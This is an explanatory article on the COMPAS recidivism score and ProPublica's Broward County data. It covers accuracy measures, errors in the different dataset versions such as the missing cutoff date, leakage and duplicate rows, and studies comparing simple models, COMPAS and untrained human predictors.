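# Predicting reoffending from the COMPAS data: accuracy limits, yes-or-no features, and whether interpretable models match black boxes

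## The COMPAS score, the Broward County records and how accuracy is measured

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a commercial tool that courts, jails and prisons in the United States use to estimate how likely a person is to commit another crime. Its maker, Northpointe, now Equivant, does not disclose the full calculation. In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published the scores of thousands of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, along with records of which of them faced new criminal charges over the next two years. This dataset, the Broward data, became a standard test of how well anyone can predict reoffending. It also bears on whether a model that fits on a card can predict as well as one that is too complex to follow or that its owner keeps secret.

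### The tool

Tim Brennan, then a professor of statistics, and Dave Wells, who ran a corrections programme in Michigan, founded Northpointe in 1989. Brennan told Angwin, Larson and colleagues for *Machine Bias* (2016), the ProPublica article that began the public argument over COMPAS, that he wanted a score that covered the major theories of why people commit crimes. That partly explains why the questionnaire is so broad, with 137 items. Staff fill in some items from criminal records and ask the defendant the rest, such as whether a parent ever went to jail or prison, how many friends take drugs illegally, how often the defendant got into fights at school, and whether "a hungry person has a right to steal". No item asks about race. The whole assessment takes an hour, according to the federal Bureau of Justice Assistance in *Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions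 (COMPAS)*.

Most of those items do not enter the recidivism score. Northpointe's manual, the *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012), lists 25 items for the general recidivism scale, mainly about criminal history, criminal associates, drug involvement and early signs of juvenile delinquency. The other items are used in scales that help staff plan treatment and supervision. The guide describes the risk score as a linear equation, in which the software multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results. For the companion scale on violent reoffending, it lists all five inputs (current age, age at first arrest, history of violence, history of non-compliance, and problems with work or education) but not their weights.

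The guide gives the example of a man of 51, first arrested at 33, whose many arrests for assault and other violence put him in the top tenth for violent history. His violence risk score is only 3 out of 10. If he were 25 and first arrested at 16, with the rest of his record unchanged, his score would be 8.

These numbers from 1 to 10 are ranks, not probabilities, so a 7 does not mean a 70 per cent chance of reoffending. Northpointe sorted a reference group of offenders by raw score and divided them into ten groups of roughly equal size. A score of 4 means that about 30 per cent of the reference group has a lower raw score than this person and about 60 per cent has a higher one. In the guide's composite group of 7,381 people, a raw recidivism score above −0.40 moves a person from "low" (1 to 4) to "medium" (5 to 7), and one above 0.20 moves the person to "high" (8 to 10). Each agency chooses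 its own reference group, so the same answers can produce a 6 in one place and an 8 in another.

*Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center* (Severson, 2026), a draft study for a New Mexico jail, reports that hundreds of jurisdictions still use COMPAS. The jail uses it to assign custody levels within 72 hours of admission, which means predicting misconduct inside the jail rather than crime outside it. The Wisconsin Department of Corrections assesses people with COMPAS from intake onwards, and the results influence their programmes and supervision. New York's parole board also has to take COMPAS scores into account. A court decision published by FindLaw describes a November 2022 refusal of parole that was overturned on administrative appeal because the board had not explained why it departed from the prisoner's low scores.

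Judges have also used COMPAS at sentencing. In 2013 a Wisconsin judge threw out a plea deal for a man who had stolen a lawnmower and some tools, after seeing the man's high violence score. The prosecutor had recommended a year in county jail, but the judge imposed two years in state prison. The judge cut the sentence to 18 months after Brennan testified that he had not designed the software for sentencing.

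### The Broward records

According to ProPublica's *Machine Bias*, the Broward County sheriff's office adopted COMPAS in 2008 instead of building another jail, hoping to identify defendants whom judges could release before trial. The county does not use the score for sentencing. Blomberg, Bales and colleagues (2010) report in *Validation of the COMPAS Risk Assessment Classification Instrument* that staff spent about twenty minutes on each person, drawing about half of the information from official records and the rest from a scripted interview. They then gave each person separate scores for reoffending, violence and failing to appear in court.

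The pretrial unit did not score everyone, partly because it had enough staff for the main jail but not for the three satellite booking sites. Lockdowns and shift changes also limited interviews. Staff did not score people who refused to talk, had severe medical or mental health problems, or were likely to post a low bond within hours. *Machine Bias* reports that staff scored nearly everyone arrested, but the counts suggest otherwise. Blomberg and colleagues found 9,408 assessments for 2009, while the jail recorded 94,253 bookings between January 2009 and late June 2010. ProPublica later obtained scores for 18,610 people over 2013 and 2014, or about 9,300 a year, so coverage had probably not grown much. The Broward data therefore describe people held long enough to be interviewed at a site with enough staff, rather than a cross-section of everyone arrested.

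ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how its reporters assembled the data. They got the scores from the sheriff through a public records request and dropped those from parole, probation and other later stages, which left 11,757 people scored before trial. They then downloaded about 80,000 criminal records, running to 1 April 2016, from the county clerk's website and matched them to the scores by first name, last name and date of birth. This method attached the wrong record in 3.75 per cent of a random sample of 400 cases. They added jail records from the sheriff and prison records from the state. They identified the case that had led to each score by looking for an arrest or charge within 30 days of the assessment. For their table of right and wrong predictions, they kept only the 7,214 people with two years of follow-up. The statistics lesson *Predicting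 Crime* describes the resulting file as having one row per person and 53 columns.

The outcome in that file is two-year recidivism, which means a new criminal charge within two years of the COMPAS assessment. ProPublica took the two-year period from Northpointe's guide, which defines the scale's target as a new misdemeanour or felony within that time. The new offence had to come after the crime that prompted the score and lead to a jail booking. Traffic tickets, arrests for missing a court date and some breaches of municipal ordinances did not count, but even minor crimes such as driving with an expired licence did.

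These records show what police and prosecutors did, which is not quite the same as what defendants did. A defendant who commits a burglary and is never caught counts as a non-reoffender, while one whom police arrest by mistake may count as a reoffender. The charges also come from one county's clerk, so a new case in neighbouring Miami-Dade would not appear. These errors and gaps limit how accurately any model can predict reoffending, and some of the apparent unpredictability in defendants' behaviour may come from policing.

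ProPublica did this to test COMPAS for racial bias. It reported that, among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45 per cent of black defendants but only 23 per cent of white defendants as medium or high risk. Northpointe rejected the analysis and defended the accuracy of its test. ProPublica put its data and calculations online, where anyone could reanalyse them.

### Measuring accuracy

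Suppose a tool rates 100 people as low, medium or high risk, and two years later the records show who faced a new charge. The figures in this table are invented for illustration.

| Rating | Reoffended | Did not reoffend | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 15 | 45 | 60 |
| Medium | 13 | 12 | 25 |
| High | 12 | 3 | 15 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

The base rate is the share of people who reoffend, here 40 per cent. Someone who knows only the base rate can predict that nobody will reoffend and be right about 60 people in 100. This is called the majority baseline, and an accuracy figure means little without this baseline for comparison. In a population where only 20 in 100 reoffend, the same prediction is right 80 per cent of the time.

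Accuracy is the share of yes-or-no predictions that turn out correct. COMPAS rates people as low, medium or high risk, so measuring its accuracy requires deciding which ratings count as a prediction of reoffending. ProPublica counted medium and high, because Northpointe's guide describes those as the scores that interest supervision agencies. Under this rule, the tool flags 40 of the 100 people in the table, and 25 of them reoffend. Of the 60 it does not flag, 45 do not reoffend. That makes 70 correct predictions out of 100, ten more than the baseline.

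The 30 mistakes are of two kinds. Fifteen of the 60 people who did not reoffend were flagged, a false positive rate of 25 per cent. Fifteen of the 40 who reoffended were not flagged, a false negative rate of 37.5 per cent. Of the 40 people flagged, 25 reoffended, or 62.5 per cent. This share is easy to confuse with accuracy, and ProPublica's much-quoted figure of 61 per cent for COMPAS is a share of this kind.

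If the line moves up so that only a high rating counts as a flag, the tool gets 12 reoffenders and 57 non-reoffenders right. Its accuracy is 69 per cent, almost the same as before, but the false positive rate falls from 25 per cent to 5 per cent and the false negative rate rises from 37.5 per cent to 70 per cent. This makes a large difference to the people in the table, but accuracy barely reflects it because it counts a needless detention and a missed reoffender as equal mistakes.

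The area under the curve (AUC) doesn't depend on where the line is drawn. It is the chance that a randomly chosen reoffender has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-reoffender, with ties counting as half. The table contains 40 × 60 = 2,400 such pairs. The 12 reoffenders with a high rating each outrank the 57 non-reoffenders with a medium or low one, which makes 684 pairs. The 13 with a medium rating each outrank the 45 with a low one, which makes 585. Another 867 pairs are ties and contribute 433.5. The total is 1,702.5 out of 2,400, an AUC of about 0.71. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1. The *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* calls values from 0.70 to 0.75 "moderate to strong". This invented tool falls in that range, although it misses more than a third of reoffenders at the lower line.

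All these figures make a model look better than it is if they come from the people it was fitted to. Given enough detail about each of the 100, a computer could memorise who reoffended and score 100 per cent, but the result would be useless for predicting what anyone else will do. So researchers fit the model to one part of the data, the training data, and measure it on another, the test data. In cross-validation, they might split the 100 people into five groups of 20, fit the model to four groups and test it on the fifth, repeat this until each group has served once as the test, and average the results. In a group of 20, one person changes accuracy by five points. Even with a fifth of the 7,214 people in ProPublica's file, chance typically moves a figure near 65 per cent by a little over one point in either direction, and many of the differences between rival models are about that size.

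### Models on cards and models in boxes

Studies of this kind often use four standard types of model. Logistic regression multiplies each fact about a person by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests, each depending on the previous result, and gives a prediction at the end of every branch. A random forest combines the predictions of hundreds of trees, each trained on a random portion of the data. Boosted trees are small trees added one after another, each fitted to the errors of the earlier ones.

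A person can read an interpretable model, such as a short tree or a regression with a handful of round weights, from inputs to prediction and check it by hand. A black-box model is one that people cannot follow, either because it is too complex or because it is secret. The code for a random forest is public, but nobody can hold several hundred trees in mind at once. COMPAS, if the guide describes it correctly, is a weighted sum simple enough to work out on paper, but Northpointe withholds the weights. A simple model that matches COMPAS has therefore matched a secret model, but perhaps not a complex one. To show that complexity does not improve accuracy, it must also match random forests and boosted trees on the same people, using the same recorded facts.

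Equivant now offers a shorter version of COMPAS, named COMPAS-R, alongside the standard tool, according to its *Risk Needs Assessments* page. COMPAS-R works by adding up points. Customers had asked for weights that are "clear and easy to explain", according to Equivant's *Behind-the-Scenes* account of the design.

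## Versions of the data and why their accuracy figures differ

Machine-learning papers often report a model's "accuracy on COMPAS", a phrase that covers at least half a dozen different tests. Researchers have selected different groups of people from the Broward data, given their models different facts about those people, and sometimes had the models predict something other than two-year recidivism. An accuracy of 66 per cent is respectable on one version of the data but barely better than guessing the same outcome for everyone on another. Some figures of 75 per cent measure how well a model predicts something other than reoffending.

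### The versions in use

Most versions come from the file of 7,214 people that ProPublica used for its table of right and wrong predictions. In that file, 3,251 people have a new charge within two years and 3,963 do not, so predicting that nobody will reoffend is right 54.9 per cent of the time. Barenstein (2019) gave these counts in *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited*, showed that the file contains too many reoffenders, and offered a corrected version with 6,216 people.

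ProPublica used a stricter selection for other parts of its analysis, mainly leaving out people whose charge date was more than 30 days from their arrest, because their records may show the wrong offence. That leaves 6,172 people. Responsibly's *Demo*, a worked example from a software toolkit for checking fairness, counts 2,809 reoffenders among them, which puts the majority baseline at 54.5 per cent. Some researchers narrow the data further. *Explainability for fair machine learning* (2020) applies the 30-day rule and keeps only black and white defendants, which leaves 5,278 people, described by ten features.

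Other versions come from dropping people with missing values, and the result depends on which columns the researcher keeps. According to *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (2021), 6,395 of the 7,214 rows have at least one blank. Keeping every column and dropping all of those rows would leave 819 people. Many of the blanks are harmless, since a person who did not reoffend has no date for a new offence.

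*Generalized and Scalable Optimal Sparse Decision Trees* (Lin, Zhong and colleagues, 2020) excludes rows with missing values and uses several versions of the data. One has 6,907 people and 12 yes-or-no features, such as "age under 21" and "more than three priors". Another has 5,020 people and 85 yes-or-no features, made mostly by placing a threshold between each pair of neighbouring values.

Another version, *compas-two-years* (2023), is on OpenML, a public library of datasets for testing machine-learning methods. It has 4,966 rows, and exactly half of them (2,483) are for reoffenders. Such an even split is unlikely to occur naturally. The file belongs to a benchmark collection whose makers transformed their datasets in a standard way, and someone evidently discarded non-reoffenders until the two groups were the same size. The majority baseline is therefore 50 per cent.

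| Version | Rows | Features | Target | Majority baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProPublica's two-year file | 7,214 | 53 columns, from which researchers choose | Two-year recidivism | 54.9% |
| Rows without missing values (Lin and colleagues) | 6,907 | 12 yes-or-no features | Two-year recidivism | About 54% |
| Barenstein's corrected file | 6,216 | As in ProPublica's file | Two-year recidivism | 63.8% |
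| ProPublica's filtered file | 6,172 | Chosen by each researcher | Usually two-year recidivism | 54.5% |
| Smaller file (Lin and colleagues) | 5,020 | 85 yes-or-no features from age and criminal record | Two-year recidivism | Not in their dataset summary |
| OpenML benchmark | 4,966 | 11 columns | Two-year recidivism | 50.0% |

Feature counts are also hard to compare, because several columns can describe the same fact. A dataset with 85 features may contain less information about each defendant than one with ten. The 11 columns in the OpenML file contain only six separate facts: sex, age, race, prior offences, juvenile misdemeanours and whether the charge was a felony. Age appears once as a number and three more times as age bands. The 12 features in the 6,907-row version describe only sex, age, juvenile record and number of priors.

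The recorded ages are also too high. Barenstein points out that ProPublica calculated them as of April 2016, when it collected the records, although COMPAS had scored these people in 2013 and 2014. The file therefore overstates everyone's age by more than a year, and some people's by three years. This hardly affects a model that treats age as a continuous variable, but a rule about defendants "under 21" describes people who were even younger when they were scored.

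### The missing cutoff date

ProPublica's criminal records stopped on 1 April 2016, so the reporters could confirm that a person had gone two years without reoffending only if COMPAS had scored that person by 1 April 2014. They applied this cutoff only to people who did not reoffend.

Two men might both be scored on 1 October 2014, eighteen months before the records end. If one faces a new charge in January 2015, ProPublica keeps him because he has reoffended within two years. If the other has no new charge by April 2016, ProPublica leaves him out because he might still get one before his two years are up. Each decision looks sensible alone, but together they leave only reoffenders among the people scored in the last nine months of the file.

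Barenstein found 998 such people. The correction is to drop everyone scored after 1 April 2014, whether or not they reoffended. All 3,963 non-reoffenders remain, so the base rate of reoffending falls from 45.1 per cent (3,251 of 7,214) to 36.2 per cent (2,253 of 6,216).

Three checks support the lower figure. In each quarter from the start of 2013 to March 2014, between 35 and 38 per cent of the people scored reoffended, but among people scored after that the rate jumps to practically 100 per cent. Barenstein also ran a survival analysis, which includes people with incomplete follow-up instead of discarding them. It gave an estimate that 34 per cent of the 10,331 people from whom ProPublica drew its two-year file reoffended within two years. An earlier cutoff, in January 2014, gives 36.3 per cent.

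The correction barely changes the accuracy of COMPAS. With medium and high ratings counted as predictions of reoffending, COMPAS is right about 65.4 per cent of people in ProPublica's file and 65.8 per cent in the corrected one. But the majority baseline, the accuracy of predicting that nobody will reoffend, rises from 54.9 to 63.8 per cent, so COMPAS's lead over it falls from about ten percentage points to two. COMPAS makes 753 more correct predictions than the baseline in the original file, but only 130 more among the 6,216 people in the corrected one.

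Accuracy stays about the same here partly by luck. It is the average of two rates, the share of non-reoffenders COMPAS clears (67.7 per cent) and the share of reoffenders it flags (62.6 per cent), weighted by the size of each group. These rates are close, so changing the group sizes has little effect on the average. The 998 extra reoffenders also had much the same ratings as the others, so removing them barely changed the share flagged. If the two groups were the same size, as in the OpenML benchmark, the same rates would give an accuracy of 65.1 per cent and a lead of 15 points, although the tool would be no better at identifying who reoffends.

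Accuracy changes more when the share of reoffenders COMPAS flags is further from the share of non-reoffenders it clears. COMPAS flags black defendants more readily than white ones, so it flags a larger share of black reoffenders and clears a smaller share of black non-reoffenders. In Barenstein's corrected data, its accuracy falls from 63.8 to 62.4 per cent for black defendants and rises from 67.0 to 68.9 per cent for white defendants. Only 30 per cent of the white defendants reoffended, so predicting that none of them would is right about 70 per cent of the time, slightly more often than COMPAS. That does not make COMPAS's ranking of white defendants worthless, because nobody chose the cutoff between low and medium risk to maximise accuracy.

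The share of flagged people who go on to reoffend falls more, from ProPublica's 61 per cent to 52 per cent, so almost half of the people whom COMPAS rated medium or high risk had no new charge within two years. The false positive rate does not change, because it depends only on non-reoffenders and the correction removes none of them. ProPublica's central finding about race therefore still holds after its mistake is corrected.

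Barenstein tested only COMPAS, whose scores existed before ProPublica built the file. Models that researchers fitted to the file learned from a sample with too many reoffenders, so they will tend to overestimate everyone's risk and predict reoffending too often. If such a model were refitted to the corrected data, it would flag fewer people, and its accuracy could well rise above the published figure even if it were no better at telling reoffenders from others. Any model can get 63.8 per cent on the corrected data by flagging nobody, and one with some ability to tell the two groups apart should do better.

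The 6,172-person selection still contains the error. Its base rate is 45.5 per cent, and a corrected version's should be nearer 36. Researchers who rebuild the records from scratch may avoid the problem. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, rebuilt them for other reasons. They gave each person a row for each screening date and, when the analysis needed a criminal history, left out people with no charge recorded near that date. Barenstein thinks they may have avoided the cutoff mistake, though they did not identify it.

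### Predicting the rating instead of the crime

A model could use the Broward data to predict either whether a person faced a new charge or how COMPAS rated that person. The COMPAS rating is easier to predict because COMPAS applies a fixed formula to facts about a defendant, and the data include some of those facts or closely related ones. Whether the defendant faces a new charge over the next two years also depends on jobs, friends, police patrols and chance.

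*Sparse Neural Additive Model* (2022) shows how easily a reader can mistake one for the other. The paper introduces a neural network that computes a separate effect for each feature and adds the effects together, so a person can inspect them one at a time. It tests this network and three other models on 6,172 people with 13 features. All four are between 75.3 and 75.6 per cent accurate, which looks like a large improvement on COMPAS's 65 per cent.

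The paper never states outright what the models predict, but its account of the results points to the COMPAS rating. It lists two-year recidivism among the five features most useful to the new network, so that cannot be the target. Predicting recidivism at any time would be far too easy with the two-year record as an input. Barenstein found only 220 people in the 7,214-person file who reoffended after the two years were up, so copying the two-year answer would be right about 97 per cent of the time. The paper also treats the weight on race as evidence of bias in COMPAS, which fits this reading.

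The 75 per cent measures how well a model can imitate COMPAS when it is also given information about the future, so it does not belong in a table of results on predicting reoffending. Imitating COMPAS is still a legitimate thing to study, and it could help outsiders work out how a secret tool behaves. But the accuracy should be compared with the majority baseline for COMPAS ratings. COMPAS rated 3,897 of the 7,214 people in the file low, so the baseline is 54 per cent if medium and high ratings both count as positive. If only a high rating counts, the baseline is 81 per cent, and an accuracy of 75 per cent would fall below it.

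### Inputs that give away too much

Even when a model predicts the right target, its input features can make a comparison with COMPAS invalid. The most common such feature is the COMPAS score itself. *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features* (2023) uses eight features on 6,128 people, and three of them are forms of a COMPAS score (two scores from 1 to 10 and a category). This may do little harm in that paper, which is about measuring fairness when people's race is uncertain. But it would invalidate a comparison between a simple model and COMPAS, because the score summarises questionnaire answers that appear nowhere else in the file, and the model would depend on the tool it was meant to replace. Such a model also wouldn't be interpretable, however short it was, because its predictions would depend partly on a formula that Northpointe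 keeps secret.

The same paper wrongly calls the Broward data the dataset "used to train the algorithm". The data record what happened to people whom COMPAS had already scored, and Northpointe has not published the data it used to build COMPAS. COMPAS therefore lacked the advantage of being fit to people from the county where it was tested, which a model has when researchers fit it to some Broward people and test it on others.

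A less obvious problem is that the eight features include the number of days each person spent in jail. For many defendants, nobody knows that number when COMPAS scores them, usually on the day they enter jail or the day after. It also depends on what a judge decided next, perhaps after seeing the score. A court therefore could not have used a model that needs this number to make predictions about those defendants at the time of scoring.

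Dates can cause an even worse problem because of the missing cutoff. Everyone in the two-year file whom COMPAS scored after 1 April 2014 is a reoffender, so a model given the scoring date can classify all 998 of them correctly without learning anything about crime. This shortcut would not work for new defendants. *Explainability for fair machine learning* lists the date of entry to jail among its ten features. If its models received that column as a calendar date, they could have used it to identify these people.

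### One person, several rows

OpenML also hosts *compass* (2022), a file with almost the same name as the balanced benchmark. It has 16,644 rows and 17 inputs, and the same user uploaded both files for the same benchmark collection. ProPublica's full file of people scored before trial contains only 11,757 people, so at least 4,887 of the rows in *compass* must be repeats.

They come from the source file, which ProPublica built to study how long people went before a violent offence. Baselight's *danofer compass*, a copy on a data-sharing site, lists 18,316 rows for this file. Analysts who study time to an event commonly divide each person's follow-up into spells, for instance between one stay in jail and the next, with one row per spell. This is correct for survival analysis, but it is a mistake to treat the rows as separate people.

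Suppose a man has three rows in the file and a researcher splits it at random into training and test data. Two of his rows may go into training and one into the test. His age, number of priors, days between arrest and screening, and recorded outcome are the same in each. A random forest with hundreds of deep trees can in effect memorise his training rows and use them to predict the test row. A tree with five questions cannot, because it puts him in a group with hundreds of others. The forest will score higher, and the gap will look like accuracy lost by using an interpretable model, when it comes only from memorisation. Of all the errors described here, this one bears most directly on the choice between simple and complex models, because it favours the complex ones.

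The usual remedy is to keep all of a person's rows on the same side of the split. This file has no names or identity numbers, so its users cannot be sure of doing that. The file has other defects. The target is recidivism at any point in the records, with no two-year limit. Four of the inputs are COMPAS scores or ratings, including one named "decile_score.1". D-Lab's *Bias in the algorithm*, a teaching text from Berkeley, shows where such names come from. ProPublica's related survival file contains the score column twice, and software renames the second copy when it loads the file. Another input, "end", marks the day a spell finished. For some people that is the day of a new offence, so the column can reveal part of the outcome.

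A file with more than 11,757 rows may list some people more than once, but the row count alone doesn't prove it. Lin and colleagues also use a file of 12,382 rows and 22 features, which could contain repeated people or people whom COMPAS scored at later stages, such as probation.

### The case against using these records as a benchmark

Careful handling would fix all of these errors, but Bao, Zhou and colleagues (2021) argue in *It's COMPASlicated* that it would not make the Broward data a good benchmark. The group, which included computer scientists and criminal justice specialists, was mainly criticizing research on algorithmic fairness, where the dataset was routinely used to test methods. They advise researchers to stop using it as a generic example of real-world data.

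They object first to the outcome, a new charge for any offence within two years. American courts accept few reasons for holding someone before trial, chiefly the risk of violent crime or flight, and this outcome measures neither. Many cases close well before two years have passed, so some of the recorded arrests happened after the pretrial period had ended. And because police patrol some neighbourhoods more than others, errors in the outcome are likely to differ by race.

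The inputs have the same weakness. Bao and colleagues cite a former public defender in New Orleans who observed that three past arrests meant little for a black man but a good deal for a white man, because police there constantly arrested black men for trivial things. A model's input is three in both cases. Who is in the data is also a problem, because nobody can observe whether a person kept in jail by a judge would have reoffended if released. The Broward scores also cover a restricted range, which tends to make any predictor look weaker than it would on a full cross-section of defendants.

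Bao and colleagues attribute the dataset's popularity partly to how computer scientists publish. Reviewers expect researchers to test a new method in the same way as earlier ones, and authors may have less than a week to add an experiment. The COMPAS data are convenient because they are free, include race labels and are known from a famous news story. Later papers must then repeat flawed experiments because those have become the standard. Bao and colleagues would prefer a well-designed simulation when a paper needs only an illustration.

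Not everyone has followed the advice. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) acknowledges the criticisms but uses the records anyway, because it improves on a method that was originally tested on them. It presents the results only as a technical comparison and warns that the data contain no reliable record of who reoffended. The survey *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) credits the dataset with drawing attention to fairness but doubts its value as an all-purpose benchmark.

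That narrower use seems defensible for comparing simple and complex models, because both are tested against the same flawed outcome. If a short rule list predicts new charges as well as a random forest does, that result is real, but it may not hold for predicting crime. If police watch young men with records more closely than other people, a model that relies on age and prior arrests will get some of its accuracy from predicting whom police arrest. With a better measure of offending, the simple model might lose that advantage, or the complex one might find patterns that noise now hides, but the Broward data cannot show which would happen.

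### Comparing two figures

COMPAS's accuracy of 65.4 per cent cannot be fairly compared with the sparse neural network's 75.6 per cent, because the two were predicting different things. A reader comparing accuracy figures should therefore check first what each model was predicting, and then which people the researchers kept in the data, what share of them reoffended, whether the cutoff error is still there and whether anyone appears twice. The inputs should all be information a court could have known at the time of scoring, and they should not include a COMPAS score if the model is meant as a rival to COMPAS.

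Subtracting the majority baseline from accuracy helps when comparing studies with different base rates, but it does not make their results fully comparable. The same COMPAS ratings beat the baseline by 15, 10 or 2 percentage points, depending only on the proportion of reoffenders in the data. AUC is a better basis for comparison because it compares reoffenders with non-reoffenders regardless of how many there are of each. Barenstein found that the ROC curves used to calculate it were practically identical in the original and corrected data. AUC can still be misleading if a study predicts the wrong target, uses a leaked date or includes the same person more than once.

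The safest comparisons are between models in the same paper, tested on the same people with the same inputs. The base rate and the way people were selected then affect every model, though not always equally, and the results at least show which model did better on that task. Repeated rows can still distort the comparison, because they favor models that memorize more of their training data.

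## How accurately people, COMPAS and algorithms have predicted reoffending

In 2016 ProPublica wrote that COMPAS "correctly predicted an offender's recidivism 61 percent of the time". Later papers usually put its accuracy at 65 or 66 per cent for the same, or nearly the same, people. The figures differ because they measure different things, and only the higher one can be compared with the accuracy of other models.

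### The 61 per cent figure

In ProPublica's two-year file of 7,214 people, COMPAS rated 3,317 people medium or high risk, and 2,035 of them, or 61 per cent, faced a new charge. Of the people it rated low risk, 69 per cent had no new charge. Its accuracy across both groups was 65.4 per cent, compared with 54.9 per cent for predicting that no one would face a new charge.

The choice of measure can reverse a comparison. Among the people COMPAS flagged, 63 per cent of black defendants and 59 per cent of white defendants reoffended, so it seems slightly better at predicting for black defendants. But its overall accuracy is about three points higher for white defendants, because it rated almost two-thirds of them low risk and its low ratings are right more often than its higher ones.

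Later figures differ slightly because papers use different samples or versions of the data. For example, the figure is 65.2 per cent for a well-known sample of 1,000 people from the same file and 65.8 per cent for the version that Barenstein corrected.

ProPublica also tested how well COMPAS ranked 10,314 defendants, using concordance, a measure similar to the AUC that also accounts for how soon people reoffend. The scores from 1 to 10 had a concordance of 0.664. The three bands (low, medium and high) had a lower concordance, 0.636, because they treat a score of 1 and a score of 4 as the same. Northpointe's study had reported 0.68. All three figures are below the 0.70 that Northpointe cited as the usual threshold for satisfactory prediction.

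### Untrained people against COMPAS

An accuracy of 65 per cent is hard to judge without knowing how well a person would do with similar facts. In *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, Dressel and Farid (2018) tested how well people with little or no experience of criminal justice could predict reoffending. They took 1,000 defendants from ProPublica's two-year file and recruited 400 participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay.

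Each participant read short descriptions of 50 defendants, and 20 participants judged each defendant. A description gave the defendant's sex and age, the current charge, whether it was a felony or a misdemeanour, the number of prior convictions, and the numbers of juvenile felony and misdemeanour charges. Participants predicted, yes or no, whether the defendant would commit another crime within two years. After each answer they learned whether they were right and how accurate they had been overall. A separate group of 400 did the same task with the defendant's race added to the description.

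In the group that did not see race, individual participants were right 62 per cent of the time on average. COMPAS was right for 65.2 per cent of the same defendants. Since 47.6 per cent of the sample reoffended, predicting that no one would reoffend would have been right 52.4 per cent of the time. Dressel and Farid then took the majority answer of the 20 participants who had judged each defendant. These pooled predictions were right 67.0 per cent of the time in the group that did not see race and 66.5 per cent in the group that did. They also ranked defendants about as well as COMPAS did, with an AUC of 0.71 against 0.70.

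Dressel and Farid concluded that COMPAS was no more accurate than untrained people. Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues, half of them from the administrative office of the US federal courts, replied that in the same results COMPAS was more accurate than individuals and about as accurate as groups of 20. Both descriptions fit the results. The groups' pooled answers were right about 18 more defendants than COMPAS was, a gap that chance could easily produce in a sample of 1,000. The comparison with individuals is more relevant to bail because a judge usually decides alone, although a judge is unlike a stranger doing paid tasks online.

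Even when participants were not told a defendant's race, their mistakes differed by race. Among defendants who did not reoffend, their pooled predictions wrongly flagged 37 per cent of black defendants and 27 per cent of white defendants. For COMPAS, the figures were 40 and 25 per cent.

### Seven features, then two

In the same study, Dressel and Farid compared COMPAS with their own models, this time on all 7,214 people. They repeatedly split the data at random, fitted each model to 80 per cent of the people, tested it on the rest and averaged the results. A logistic regression was 66.6 per cent accurate with the seven facts from the descriptions and 66.8 per cent accurate with only two, age and the number of prior convictions. COMPAS was 65.4 per cent accurate.

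Dressel and Farid also tried a support vector machine, a more flexible method that can draw a curved boundary between predicted reoffenders and everyone else. It used all seven features and was 65.2 per cent accurate, so neither the five extra features nor the extra flexibility helped.

In its *Official Response to Science Advances*, the journal that published the study, Equivant disputed the description of COMPAS as a tool with 137 inputs. It said that the risk score uses only six, and that most of the questionnaire concerns a person's needs. Northpointe's guide lists 25 items for the recidivism scale, which the software may combine into those six inputs. Equivant's correction is fair, and it makes the contrast with a two-feature model less dramatic, but it doesn't affect the accuracy comparison, which depends only on the scores COMPAS gave.

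Equivant also suspected that Dressel and Farid developed and tested the two-feature model on the same people, which would exaggerate its accuracy. The random splits answer this objection, and a model with two weights can overfit only slightly to data on several thousand people anyway. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), a paper on combining human and machine judgments, reports a separate check in which a small logistic regression on age and priors reached an AUC of 0.72 on the 1,000 defendants whom Dressel and Farid's participants had judged.

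A narrower version of the objection still holds. The models' lead of about one point could come from their being fitted to people from Broward County, which COMPAS was not. Equivant welcomed the near-tie as further confirmation that COMPAS predicts well, since pooling many people's judgments is known to be a strong method.

### The 2020 reply

Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, argued that Dressel and Farid had made the task unusually easy for people. (This Lin is not the author of the sparse-tree paper discussed earlier.) The descriptions contained only a few facts, most of them highly relevant. Participants got immediate feedback, whereas judges may never learn what happened to the people they released. Almost half of the defendants reoffended, so participants who expected reoffending about half the time were close to the actual rate.

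The researchers varied each of these conditions. They gave feedback to only some participants. Two of the four datasets came from the Broward records and used the same 1,000 defendants, one with any new arrest as the outcome and the other with only arrests for violent crimes. The other two came from the Level of Service Inventory–Revised (LSI-R), another commercial risk questionnaire, and covered 311 people under correctional supervision in a midwestern state and 1,954 people on probation in a southwestern one. The researchers could add information on ten risk factors for these people, such as drinking, work and companions.

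The 645 participants made 50 predictions each. They chose a probability from a 30-point scale instead of answering yes or no, but the scale left out exactly 50 per cent, so every answer still implied a yes or a no. The bonus rewarded accurate probabilities.

The results on the original task were close to those of 2018. Participants with feedback were right 64 per cent of the time and those without it 62 per cent. COMPAS was 65 per cent accurate, and a logistic regression fitted to the other 6,214 people in the file was 68 per cent accurate. The table combines both studies' results for these 1,000 defendants.

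| Prediction | Accuracy | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody reoffends (majority baseline) | 52.4% | Follows from the base rate |
| Individuals without feedback | 62% | Lin, Jung and colleagues |
| Individuals with feedback, all 50 answers | 62% | Dressel and Farid |
| Individuals with feedback, last ten answers | 64% | Lin, Jung and colleagues |
| COMPAS | 65.2% | Dressel and Farid |
| Majority of 20 people who saw race | 66.5% | Dressel and Farid |
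| Majority of 20 people who did not see race | 67.0% | Dressel and Farid |
| Logistic regression | 68% | Lin, Jung and colleagues |

With 1,000 defendants, a figure in this range typically varies by chance by about 1.5 points either way. The 64 per cent is less certain because it comes from the last ten answers of only 48 participants. The order of neighbouring rows is therefore weak evidence of which is more accurate, but the gap of about six points between an individual and the logistic regression is probably real.

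People did much worse at predicting arrest for a violent crime, which happened to only 11 per cent of the defendants. COMPAS and the logistic regression were both 89 per cent accurate, while participants were 83 per cent accurate with feedback and 60 per cent accurate without it. Participants still predicted far too many violent arrests, even though the researchers had repeatedly told them the base rate.

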